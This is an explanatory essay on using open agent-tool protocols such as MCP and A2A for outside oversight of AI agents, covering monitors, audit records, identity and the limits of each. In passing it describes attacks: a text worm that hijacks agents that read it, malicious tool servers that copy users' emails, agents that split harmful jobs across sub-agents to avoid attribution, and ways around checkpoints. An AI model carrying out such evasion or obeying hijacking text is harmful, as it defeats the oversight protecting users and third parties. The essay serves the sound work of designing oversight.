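# Open protocols between AI agents and their tools as chokepoints for outside oversight

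## How AI agents call tools, and what outside oversight means

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop and can choose and carry out actions by calling tools. Tools are software functions outside the model that do things such as search a database, edit a file or send a payment. More and more of these calls use open protocols, which are published rules that let programs from different makers exchange messages. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

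Shared protocols exist mainly to save developers work, but they may also help people who want to keep agents in check. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) point out in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that a standard format for agents' actions offers an opportunity for attribution, oversight and certification. It is much less clear whether a regulator or auditor who does not build or run an agent could use that opportunity to watch what the agent does, check it later or stop it. Much depends on how tool calls work.

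### From a model's output to an action

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money on its own. The host is the application that runs the model, holds the user's permissions and makes tool calls on the model's behalf. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are both hosts. The host sends each call to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents.

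*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a user asks an agent to write documentation for some source code. The host is connected to two tool servers, one that reads and writes files and one that fetches web pages. The host first queries each server for its tools, and receives a name, a plain-language description and a list of expected inputs for each tool. It gives this list to the model together with the user's request. The model then outputs a structured request, which may be to read a certain file. The host passes the request to the file server, adds the file's contents to the model's input and runs the model again. The next output may request a web page about a function in the code. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the host stops it after too many calls or too long a wait. The model outputs only text throughout,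 and the file server writes the new README file to the user's disk.

A tool call is short. In the weather example in the Model Context Protocol documentation, the request contains the tool's name, a city, a choice of units and a number that matches the reply to the request. The server replies with text or other content, which the host passes to the model.

Any such action passes through at least one ordinary program, the host, and usually a second, the tool server, before it has an effect. These programs can keep a log, apply a rule or refuse a request without anyone having to understand the inside of the model. This is the technical basis for the hope of overseeing agents at the point where they use tools. But the owner of these programs is often the party an outsider would want to check.

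### The Model Context Protocol

Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pair of AI application and tool. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools could take a thousand connectors. With a common protocol, each of the 110 programs implements the same rules once.

MCP has three parts: hosts, clients and servers. The client is a component inside the host, and the host creates one for every server it uses. When Visual Studio Code connects to a server for the error-tracking service Sentry and another for local files, it runs two clients, one for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host. Someone who watches one tool server therefore sees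 the requests that reach it, but not the user's instructions or the agent's calls to other servers, unless the host has passed some of that along.

Messages can travel in two standard ways, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) calls transports. With the first, stdio, the host starts the tool server as a process on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through the operating system. The second, Streamable HTTP, sends each message as a web request to a server that may be anywhere on the internet and serve many users at once. Developers may also write their own transports if they keep the message format.

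This difference matters a great deal for oversight. A stdio call never crosses a network on its way to the tool server, so an outsider has nothing to intercept between the agent and the server. (The server may then contact the internet, but that traffic need not follow MCP.) A remote call leaves the machine and arrives at a server that another organisation may run, log and answer for. Local servers pose a further problem because many run with all the operating-system privileges of the agent that started them and without any isolation, as Bühler and colleagues describe.

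The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025 requires hosts to obtain a user's explicit consent before they invoke any tool, and later drafts repeat the requirement. But a host that skips the consent screen can still send valid messages, because MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", according to the draft Model Context Protocol specification. The duty to comply falls on whoever builds the application.

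The protocol spread quickly. Anthropic engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for custom connectors, which had limited models' access to useful data. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for services including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. The turning point came in March 2025, when OpenAI, a direct competitor, adopted the protocol. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025), OpenAI started with its toolkit for building agents and planned to add support to the ChatGPT desktop application and its developer interface over the following months.

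On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its leading members. Under the arrangement announced in Model Context Protocol (2025), the existing maintainers continue to make technical decisions.

None of this obliges anyone to use MCP. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of such standards to network effects, because each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the rest, while developers remain free to deviate from it. Oversight that relies on MCP therefore depends on developers continuing to follow it voluntarily, though the practice is now well established in the industry.

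### Agents that call other agents

A companion protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers the case where one agent hands work to another. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), explains that each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its abilities and address in a standard form, which other agents consult to decide where to send a task. On Huawei's phones, for instance, the built-in assistant can pass a long-running job to an agent inside an app. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the protocol joined MCP at the AAIF in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. The calling agent gets a card, a task number and progress updates but, as the AAIF explains, cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The second agent may then make its own MCP calls to finish the job, and an overseer who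 follows only the first agent's calls will not see them.

### Deployers' controls and outside overseers

"Oversight" covers three activities with different requirements. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, monitoring means watching its calls as they happen, which requires a live view of the traffic. Auditing means checking records afterwards, perhaps once a quarter. It requires complete, unaltered records but no live view, and it can show that a payment broke the rules but not prevent it. Enforcement means blocking or limiting calls, for example by refusing any payment above a set sum. It requires a position in the path of the call and decisions fast enough for the agent to get on with its work.

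Who does the checking also matters. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work, and most of what is called "MCP governance" is deployers controlling their own agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's blog gives a fair picture of the practice. Its posts on the subject cover how the payments company MoonPay brought its many MCP connections under control, how large firms handle agent identity and access, and how to set up a gateway, an intermediary between hosts and tool servers that can log, change or refuse calls. A company buys or installs these controls for itself and decides what they permit.

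AgentBound, a system built by Bühler and colleagues, illustrates how well such controls can work. It is designed to guard against malicious tool servers, such as a seemingly innocent Google Maps server with hidden code that redirects requests to an attacker's address. Following the model of Android permissions, each server gets a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, and an enforcement program confines it to that list. The team generated manifests automatically for existing servers and asked the servers' developers to review them; those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. The enforcement program added an average of 0.6 milliseconds, which suggests that stopping a call, or what a call sets off, can add almost no delay.

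AgentBound protects the deployer from bad software, but it does little to protect others from the deployer, who can loosen the manifest or turn AgentBound off. A fraudster who uses an agent to steal pensioners' savings has no reason to install a control that would interfere, and a careless firm may neglect to install it.

An overseer is a party independent of both the deployer and the model's developer that monitors, audits or restricts an agent. Possible overseers draw their powers from different sources. A regulator has legal authority to demand records or impose penalties. An accredited auditor depends on a legislature or a customer to make the audit a condition of doing business. Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it. A payment network can decline a transaction under rules that its members have accepted by contract.

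Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, sketches what the financial candidates might do: register the wallets that agents control, cap the value or volume of their payments, flag unusual activity and hold reserve powers to cut agents off in an emergency. Denton would consider giving the emergency powers to central banks, where financial stability is at risk, and the register to consumer regulators. These are one official's personal suggestions, not Bank policy, but they show how specific an outside role can be. They also apply to payments, where intermediaries already have legal duties to monitor and block, and most tools have no equivalent intermediaries.

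### Seeing and blocking

Denton takes the underlying idea from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). *Weaponized Interdependence* examines how states use economic networks to coerce one another. It argues that networks of money and information tend to grow hubs, a few nodes with far more connections than the others, even though the networks may look decentralised. A state with legal authority over a hub can gain the power to observe what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and the power to cut others off (the chokepoint effect).

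Both effects appear in the history of SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international transfers. According to Lawfare, the United States used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to find organisations that funded terrorist groups. In 2012, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into disconnecting Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman contrast this with the internet, where the United States could oblige hub companies to supply information but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another state's exclusion. Observation and exclusion are therefore separate powers, and each requires jurisdiction over the hub and an institution able to give it orders, as well as a position in the network.

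The theory fits MCP awkwardly because a protocol is not a hub. When a bank's agent calls a supplier's tool server, the message does not travel through the AAIF. Whoever controls the specification has considerable influence over how thousands of programs behave, but cannot see their traffic or shut it off. If agents have chokepoints, they lie in the systems that use the protocol: popular hosts, large gateways, or tool servers that many agents cannot do without. Whether such hubs will form and last is disputable. An older school, represented by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected networks to have many possible hubs and their imbalances to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman argued against that view, and Denton sides with them, expecting concentration even in cryptocurrency.

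### A yardstick from computer security

Computer scientists met a version of this problem half a century ago. Engineers had tried to secure shared computers by hunting for flaws and repairing them one at a time, a method that could never prove the last flaw gone. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, proposed a different starting point, the reference monitor. This is a single mechanism that stands between every user or program and everything they might want to use, and allows only what the recorded permissions allow. It has to meet three conditions:

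- It is always invoked. No route leads around it, a property that security engineers call complete mediation.
- It is tamper-proof, so that those subject to it cannot change or disable it.
- It is small enough for someone to verify that it works.

A checkpoint on MCP traffic has obvious difficulty meeting these criteria. An agent that can also run commands on its machine or operate a web browser has other ways to get the same result. The deployer can edit any log it keeps. Hosts are large applications that change often, so they are hard to verify, although a gateway with a narrow job might be easier. The owner of an Air Force computer also wanted the monitor to work, whereas under outside oversight the machine's owner may have the most to gain if the monitor fails.

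Even a perfect reference monitor cannot prevent harm that an agent does within its permissions, a limit Bühler and colleagues acknowledge in their own system. For example, an agent allowed to send email can send a cruel or fraudulent message.

However, the three conditions may be stricter than some overseers need. Denton thinks financial controls need not be perfect, as long as they make bad conduct difficult enough. A tax authority, for example, catches evaders without seeing every transaction. The full standard applies where a single missed tool call could do grave damage, but partial coverage could still be worth having for auditing a large population of mostly law-abiding deployers.

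### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with the protocol. One camp would build oversight into it, so that every conforming host and server produces the records and accepts the controls that an overseer needs. A second would keep the protocol neutral, so that it only carries messages, and put the oversight duties on the organisations at either end. A third would give nobody a chokepoint, because they believe a power to watch and block agents will eventually be used for surveillance, exclusion or private advantage.

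Six questions divide them:

1. What does a tool call reveal, and where can someone stop it?
2. Can an outsider get past encryption, or else obtain records it can verify?
3. How much of what agents do passes through the protocol at all?
4. What can an overseer infer about an agent's conduct from its tool calls alone?
5. What have payment networks achieved by blocking transactions, and at what cost?
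6. Who has the authority to require a protocol to support oversight?

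## The case for building oversight into the protocol

People who want oversight built into the protocol argue that improving the model is not enough. Training may make an agent less likely to commit fraud, but when fraud does happen, someone still has to identify whose agent it was, recover the victim's money and warn other businesses. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore call for "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it deals with the world. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect everyone on the road, whereas driving lessons improve one driver at a time.

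An agent does harm by interacting with something else, such as a bank, a website or another agent. Chan and colleagues see leverage here, because "restricting an agent's interactions correspondingly restricts the agent's potential negative impacts". If the banks, shops and tool servers that agents need all required the same credentials in the same format, an agent whose developer ignored safety could do little, and nobody would have to inspect the model or win the developer's cooperation. Web browsers already warn users about pages without encryption, and a certification system could likewise warn businesses about agents that lack certain safeguards.

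### Knowing whose agent it is

Much of this depends on attribution. Chan and colleagues would begin with identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions. A car's number plate similarly leads to a registered person without displaying a name. For agents, a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Denton's suggested register of agents' wallets applies the same idea to payments.

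One of their examples is a man who took more than 10 million dollars in royalties from Spotify by generating songs automatically and streaming them from fake accounts. Such a scheme requires one person to pass for many, which is much harder if each account must be traceable to a real person.

An agent ID would give each running copy of an agent its own identifier. Existing login tokens identify the account calling a service, but they do not carry over to the next service the agent uses. If an agent splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and hands them to sub-agents, each service receives only its own piece. An ID that links the sub-agents to the original would let an investigator connect the pieces. It would also help an overseer follow a task that one agent passes to another through A2A.

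The ID could also carry certificates, which are claims about the agent that someone else can check and, if necessary, revoke. A certificate might list the tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. The hard part is making sure that the claims are true, because a protocol can't make the issuer honest. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without carrying out any checks. One researcher found that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

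Identification also has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues accept that a loss of anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked activity logs would show criminals which agents are worth attacking. They conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents.

### Separating, stopping and undoing

The second group of proposals concerns what happens during an interaction. With an agent channel, a bank or booking site would give agents a separate entrance from the pages that people use. The entrance could be a software interface, such as MCP, which Chan and colleagues cite as an example, or a reserved block of internet addresses. The benefit is clearest in an emergency. Researchers have shown that a piece of text can act as a worm, hijacking an agent that reads it and making the agent pass it on. If such a worm began to spread, the bank could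 close the agents' entrance and keep serving its human customers.

Agents would need a reason to use the separate channel. A service could offer them faster responses there or allow more requests per minute. In early 2025 agents also had trouble with websites designed for people, which made a dedicated interface attractive. An agent that can use those websites as well as a person can has little need for one. Chan and colleagues expected the interface's advantage to fade and thought that establishing channels might therefore be urgent.

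An oversight layer consists of a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface for intervening. If an agent is about to empty a bank account, for instance, the monitor flags the payment and the agent waits. A person or a trusted program then approves it, rejects it or supplies missing information. The layer can also record who approved what, which helps settle responsibility later.

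In most of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user or manager fills this role, so the layer serves only the deployer unless somebody gives an outsider access to it. They argue for public intervention because companies may not provide enough oversight on their own. Social media companies have not given users fine control over sensational content, which brings in advertising money, and AI companies might be equally slow to let users limit an agent's purchases or exposure to advertisements. Even a good layer fails if it raises so many alarms that people stop reading them.

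Chan and colleagues propose incident reporting and rollbacks for use after something has gone wrong. Their reporting system would accept reports from agents as well as people. The deployer of one agent cannot see how its messages affect another company's agent, but the second agent may notice. Such reports could be especially useful for agents that run on private computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. The system's operators would need to filter out floods of false reports, and someone would have to act on the true ones. The public AI incident databases that existed when Chan and colleagues wrote did not commit any government or company to respond.

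Rollbacks would cancel or reverse an agent's actions. Banks already void fraudulent payments, so in finance the task is largely to make existing procedures faster and easier to access. Elsewhere, someone would have to build the means of reversal and a way to request it. Sellers may resist because they cannot rely on orders that might be cancelled, but legislators have overcome similar resistance before, as when American law gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card charges. Chan and colleagues concede that no one can undo an injury caused by a robot. They do list stolen information among the things rollbacks might address, although deleting one copy does little good if the thief has made another.

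Some of these proposals need a protocol more than others. IDs and certificates lose most of their value if every service uses a different format. Refunds and incident investigations depend far more on institutions. A standard message can carry a refund request, but only a law or a contract can oblige the merchant to pay. Chan and colleagues similarly describe agent infrastructure as "a platform for policies and norms" and not a complete solution.

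### Protocols as disclosure

*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) makes the bolder claim, taken from O'Reilly, that "every networking protocol can also be thought of as a system of disclosures". When a browser requests a page, its request has to identify the page in a fixed format, and the server's reply has to indicate whether it can supply that page. The disclosure is part of the communication, so neither side files a separate report.

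They conclude from this that rules governments add to an existing market are often out of date, easy to bypass or difficult to enforce. A protocol can instead build rules into the system itself, "making compliance through disclosure automatic, enforcement continuous". For agents, this could mean requiring every tool call to name the deployer and point to a valid permission. Servers would refuse any call that did not comply.

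Moure and colleagues are mainly concerned with competition and do not set out that scheme. They fear that a few AI companies will lock in customers by hoarding conversation histories and other personal data. They want large platforms to open their interfaces to competing AI applications, and AI companies to let users take an assistant's "memory" elsewhere, possibly through MCP. They favor open protocols because a shared standard reduces "any one firm's ability to act as a chokepoint", whereas an overseer who hopes to use MCP as a chokepoint wants nearly the opposite.

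The two aims are still compatible in some forms. A rule that every message must carry a certain label applies to everyone and gives no company the power to shut others out. Open banking, the favourite precedent of Moure and colleagues, works roughly like this. European law makes banks open customers' accounts to outside firms at the customer's request, but only to licensed firms and with strong checks on the customer's identity. Many firms can therefore enter under the same conditions. The technical standard alone would not have achieved this without legislation and licensing authorities.

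The claim that compliance is automatic is also too broad. A protocol discloses information to the party at the other end, so a regulator won't see an agent's request to a tool server unless somebody keeps the message and passes it on. Enforcement is automatic only for rules whose breach stops the connection from working. MCP's consent rule isn't enforced this way, because a host can skip it and still connect.

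### A regulator that takes part

One way to get information to a regulator is to include the regulator in the exchange between agents. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), who work at two American national laboratories, develop this approach for nuclear licensing in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*. A company that wants approval for a new reactor in the United States must answer formal questions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), often over several years. The reactor developer NuScale received more than 4,000 such questions and spent over 500 million dollars on its application. Dave and colleagues designed the Regulatory Context Protocol (RCP), which adds rules to A2A, so that the company's and the NRC's agents could handle the routine part of this process.

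Each RCP message is labeled with a type from a closed list, which separates casual requests for information from formal questions with legal consequences. Other fields give the sender, recipient, time, official docket number, the task the message belongs to, the regulation at issue and the technical subject. Another label marks the contents as public, proprietary or subject to one of two kinds of security restriction.

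An intermediary can read these fields and act on them without interpreting the text. For example, it can send proprietary answers to the closed part of the docket, or hold back a formal question until a named official has signed it. This is much more reliable than using a language model to infer what a message is for. The fields do not show whether an answer is correct, and neither does a tamper-proof log. Dave and colleagues warn that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination", so they require agents to cite a source for each binding claim and leave unsupported claims to a human author.

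A neutral host delivers all messages between the two sides and adds them to a permanent, signed record. The design forbids any exchange between the agents outside this record.

The team's pilot was a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium purification system, with one group of agents acting for the NRC and another for the applicant. The host enforced the message types and sensitivity labels and logged every exchange. In one run, the regulator's agent asked about the software's alarm settings, received an answer and asked a follow-up question, all in under two minutes. In another, the agent requested test results twice and got unsatisfactory replies, so it drafted a formal question and stopped for a human reviewer.

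The same team built both sides, and these runs did not include an applicant who mislabels documents or tries to avoid the record. Dave and colleagues project that RCP would cut the cost of a review from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million and shorten it from 42 months to 15, but the cost figures depend on their own assumptions about how much work agents can take over. They expect institutional obstacles to be harder than technical ones, since adoption would require formal rulemaking by the regulator.

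The example is encouraging mainly because its circumstances are favourable. The messages are addressed to the NRC, so it does not need to intercept them. The applicant must use whatever channel the NRC demands to get a licence. Tax returns and bank supervision offer similar conditions, but an agent that shops online or writes code does not send its messages to a regulator.

Under RCP, the regulator also can't see tool calls. Agents inside each organisation consult private files and analysis programs, typically through MCP, and Dave and colleagues deliberately keep that traffic private. The NRC sees what the applicant's agents tell it, but not what they did to prepare the answer. An overseer could require deployers to send records of selected tool calls to a similar host, and RCP's message fields would be a useful model for those records. But this would still be a reporting duty, which depends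 on deployers sending everything they should.

### Why early action might matter

Bucknall and colleagues use the history of the internet to argue against delay in adding any new fields, identities or records that oversight needs. The internet's first users were academics who largely trusted one another, and its designers did not make security a priority. In November 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of all those connected. Around the same time, the researcher Steve Bellovin pointed out that the basic protocols could not check whether a message came from its stated address. Engineers developed remedies for many such weaknesses, but people took a very long time to adopt them.

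| Upgrade | What it adds | Published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption of web traffic | 2000 | In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default |
| IPv6 | A successor to the internet's older addressing protocol | 1998 | About 50% of internet users in 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Proof that the directory of domain names has given a genuine answer | 2005 | Below 10% in 2026 |
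| RPKI | Proof that a network may announce a route to certain addresses | 2012 | 50% coverage, reached only recently |

The technology worked in all four cases, but Bucknall and colleagues say practical burdens and weak incentives slowed its adoption. Early adopters took on the burdens immediately and gained little until others followed, while the older version still worked with everyone. Delay was risky. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally announced a false route that took the site down worldwide, according to Chan and colleagues. RPKI addresses this kind of weakness, yet networks have been slow to install it.

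HTTPS eventually became an exception to this pattern. It spread early in online payments, where the card industry required it, but most other website owners saw no reason to adopt it. Bucknall and colleagues credit three developments with changing this: the service Let's Encrypt made the necessary certificates cheap and easy to get, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted pages, and the US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

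They suggest equivalents for MCP. Developers could get free tools that automatically scan and certify tool servers. The official software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build hosts and servers, could warn users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies and government agencies could require certification for critical servers. None of this can start until the specification defines the relevant security features, and it does not yet define many important ones.

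The comparison has weak points. IPv6 exists chiefly to provide more addresses, so its slow progress is better evidence about upgrades in general than about security. Four slow cases are also no basis for estimating how often protocols change quickly. Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP has the conditions in which a security deficit could build up, but they do not claim to have shown that one exists.

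Outside oversight may be harder to spread than the history of HTTPS suggests. A shop that adopted HTTPS protected its own customers and sales, whereas a deployer that sends records to a regulator gets extra work and a greater chance of a fine. Free tools would lower the cost but would not give deployers a reason to send records, and a default setting helps only with deployers who do not care enough to change it. A mandate is therefore more important for oversight than free tools or default settings, the other two things that drove HTTPS adoption.

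### What happened to MCP's own rules

MCP has already gone through a similar change on a smaller scale with authorization, the rules that decide which programs may use a server and on whose behalf. The November 2024 version had none. In March 2025 the maintainers added a framework based on OAuth, the widely used standard that lets people give an application access to, say, their calendar without sharing their password. The user approves the request, and the calendar service issues a token that the application presents with each call. Authorization remained optional, but remote servers that used it had to follow the standard. A June 2025 revision tied each token to a particular server, so that a malicious server could not collect tokens meant for another.

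Registration was the most troublesome part. OAuth requires a service to identify the application requesting access, and developers have traditionally registered each application by hand. That is impractical when many hosts may connect to thousands of servers. The March 2025 rules therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself automatically with a new server and receives an identifier. The application also supplies a return address, where the server later sends the code that gives access to the user's account. If the server accepts any address from anyone, an attacker can register their own, send the victim a link to a genuine approval page and receive the code once the victim agrees.

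Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found this weakness in almost every server they could test for it. They used security search engines to locate 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% had no authentication. Another 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration. After removing duplicates and servers they could not test, they had 119 left. Of these, 115 (96.6%) had a registration flaw, and 114 accepted any return address.

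The 96.6% figure does not describe MCP servers in general, because Zhou and colleagues chose the 119 servers for their support of dynamic registration. They also had to exclude 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, which may well have been better protected. Careless use of OAuth is not unique to MCP, either. An earlier study that they cite found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

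Still, developers do not always follow a protocol's rules. Zhou and colleagues think that many implemented only as much as they needed to make a connection. MCP required applications to use a one-time secret that makes a stolen code useless, for instance, but 81 of the 119 servers accepted requests that left it out or weakened it. Those servers worked, and their users had no obvious sign that anything was missing. Developers could neglect an oversight field in the same way unless servers refused calls without it.

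Registration also matters for attribution, since it is the nearest thing MCP has to an agent ID. In November 2025 the maintainers began to favour client ID metadata documents over dynamic registration, which they kept as a fallback for older programs. The new method ties an application's identity to a document at a web address, so an impostor cannot simply make up an identity. It identifies the application, such as a code editor, but not the person or company using it to run an agent.

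Compatibility was also a factor in a decision in April 2026. OX Security showed that MCP's official SDKs pass the command for starting a local server straight to the operating system, so an attacker who can alter a host's settings can run any program. One proposed fix was to let hosts launch only verified servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes trustworthy settings, which host developers are responsible for protecting. The fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published the required manifest.

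### Late repair

In July 2026, however, the maintainers did break compatibility. Model Context Protocol (2026) called the new version the largest revision since launch. The new version deprecated dynamic registration, which means that developers should stop using it, though it has not yet been removed. The same announcement set a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The maintainers also updated four of the official SDKs and published migration notes. By then, the SDKs were being downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times the figure at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

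This counts against the strongest version of the argument for acting quickly. MCP has some advantages over the early internet, because a small group can decide on a change and a few SDKs can carry it into many programs. But publishing a rule is easier than getting servers to adopt it. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers from the protocol's first year probably still rely on assumptions since dropped from the specification. A count of the servers that have switched to the new rules would be better evidence than the release notes.

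The July revision also gave operators a reason to upgrade. Remote servers that used to need special arrangements to track each session can now run on ordinary web infrastructure, which makes them simpler to operate. Operators would get no such benefit from a requirement to identify deployers or keep records for a regulator. Changing the protocol late may therefore be feasible when developers want the change but much harder when the change is for oversight, which would probably need a legal mandate whenever it was added.

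Acting early also carries a risk. Chan and colleagues warn that harmful or ineffective infrastructure can become as entrenched as missing security. If the maintainers add fields for overseers before anyone knows which ones an investigator or auditor would use, thousands of developers may spend years filling in the wrong ones. Chan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how such infrastructure will be updated. MCP's twelve-month rule is a first step.

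## The case for a neutral protocol with oversight at its ends

People who want MCP to stay neutral think the protocol should deliver messages, and that the programs and organisations at either end should decide which messages to send, accept or refuse. They can think this without wanting less oversight. Their main argument comes from computer network design and is older than the web.

### The end-to-end argument

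Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark published the argument in 1984 in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They observed that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. A network can perform only part of such a function, so the applications still have to do the whole job.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The network may damage the data, but so may a faulty disk, a bug in the copying program or a crash halfway through. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these dangers. The two computers can catch all of these errors by comparing the finished copy with the original and starting again if they differ. Error checks inside the network then only save time by making repeat transfers rarer.

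Programmers at MIT assumed their files were safe because their network checked each packet of data as it travelled from one gateway to the next. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while the data sat in its memory, where no check applied. Over time this corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

Consent to a tool call works the same way as the file transfer. Suppose an agent is about to email a client, and someone wants to know whether the user agreed. The host asked the user and received the answer, so if MCP required a consent label on every message, the label would only repeat the host's claim. Checking whether the email breaks a company's rules also requires information the protocol doesn't have, including the user's job, the earlier conversation and the rules themselves.

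Problems can also start at the tool server. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that worked normally for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. An agent's request to send an email would have looked the same before and after the change, because the copying took place inside the server. Only inspecting the server's code or the emails it sent would have revealed the problem.

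In their 1984 paper, Saltzer, Reed and Clark accepted putting a partial version of a function in the network if it makes the system faster or cheaper. By that reasoning, MCP could carry fields that help a gateway sort calls, as long as nobody mistakes them for proof of good conduct.

The history of the internet gives a second reason to keep protocols small. In the 1980s the main competitor to the internet's protocols was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer manufacturers. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, its committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built working versions. They had to reconcile so many interests that the result was enormously complex, and it was hard to get different makers' products to work together. By the early 1990s many of those committees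 were using the internet's protocols to coordinate their own work by email.

A protocol that tried to satisfy every country's regulators could become as unwieldy as OSI. But OSI's failure is a weak argument against a modest change to MCP. OSI failed partly because its competitor already had a large and growing base of users. Today MCP has the users, so developers are unlikely to abandon it over one extra field.

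### What MCP leaves to the host

MCP's designers divided the work much as the end-to-end argument recommends. According to Model Context Protocol's description of the architecture, the host controls connections, handles the user's authorization decisions and enforces security policies. Tool servers "should be extremely easy to build", and the core protocol provides only the minimum that both sides need. Other features can be added as extensions, but these work only if both host and server choose to support them, so an oversight feature added this way would apply only where both had opted in.

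The rules are also worded less strictly for hosts than for tool servers. In the specification, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks one that developers may set aside for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that servers MUST check inputs, control access and limit how often their tools can be called. It states that host applications SHOULD let a person refuse a call, show the inputs before sending them and log tool use for audit.

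The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification says that hosts "must" obtain consent before invoking any tool, but the word is in lower case. Under the convention set out on the same page, only the capitalised words have formal force. A developer could therefore leave out both the consent screen and the audit log and still reasonably claim to conform.

This flexibility is practical because no single rule on consent would suit every agent. An agent that reconciles a company's accounts overnight has nobody at the screen to approve each step, so the company may prefer to set limits in advance. If a coding assistant asked permission before opening every file, its users would learn to click "yes" without reading.

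The maintainers have continued to simplify the protocol. The July 2026 revision deprecated protocol-level logging, as the Agentic AI Foundation explained before the revision was released. That feature let tool servers send diagnostic messages to hosts. Overseers lost little because it was never an audit trail for outsiders, but the change moved MCP further from the record-keeping protocol that some of them would like.

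Bucknall and colleagues worry about how much responsibility this arrangement places on developers and users. They note that even the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of tool servers, relies on its community for moderation, and that scanning of the servers' source code has been deferred to a later version. A small company that picks a server from the catalogue may be the only one to examine it, and may lack the expertise to do so.

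### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, a dispute over how the official SDKs start local tool servers challenged the division of responsibility. OX Security, which sells software security products, wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs, but Anthropic left it to each host's developer to protect the host's settings.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposed either verified manifests or a list of approved commands, and every project built on the SDKs would have inherited the protection. OX put the SDKs' reach at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, and argued that it made no sense to wait for so many developers to solve the same problem separately.

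OX's list of affected products supports the argument. Of the ten flaws it listed at publication, three had a patch, one had a warning, and six were marked only as "reported". Developers who try to fix the problem may also fail. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog, gives the example of the AI application builder Flowise, whose developers filtered the settings but did not close the gap. OX has a commercial interest in making the danger look large, and the figure of 200,000 is an upper estimate, but neither fact explains the slow repairs.

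VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* found only one word on the record from Anthropic, which called the behaviour "expected", and took the rest of the company's position from OX. The MCP project's security policy gives the reasoning more clearly, and Bucknall and colleagues say the maintainers updated it to clarify the point. A user who runs a local server has already allowed it to run code on the machine, and the host has full control over any server it starts, so the link between them cannot protect either from the other. Model Context Protocol states that this link "is not a sandbox", and makes anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges responsible for isolating them.

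Anthropic's best technical point, according to VentureBeat, was that a filter in the SDK would either break local servers or push the problem into the next layer of software. This resembles the file-transfer example. An SDK cannot distinguish a developer's instruction to start a program from an intruder's, but the host's developer at least knows who can change the settings.

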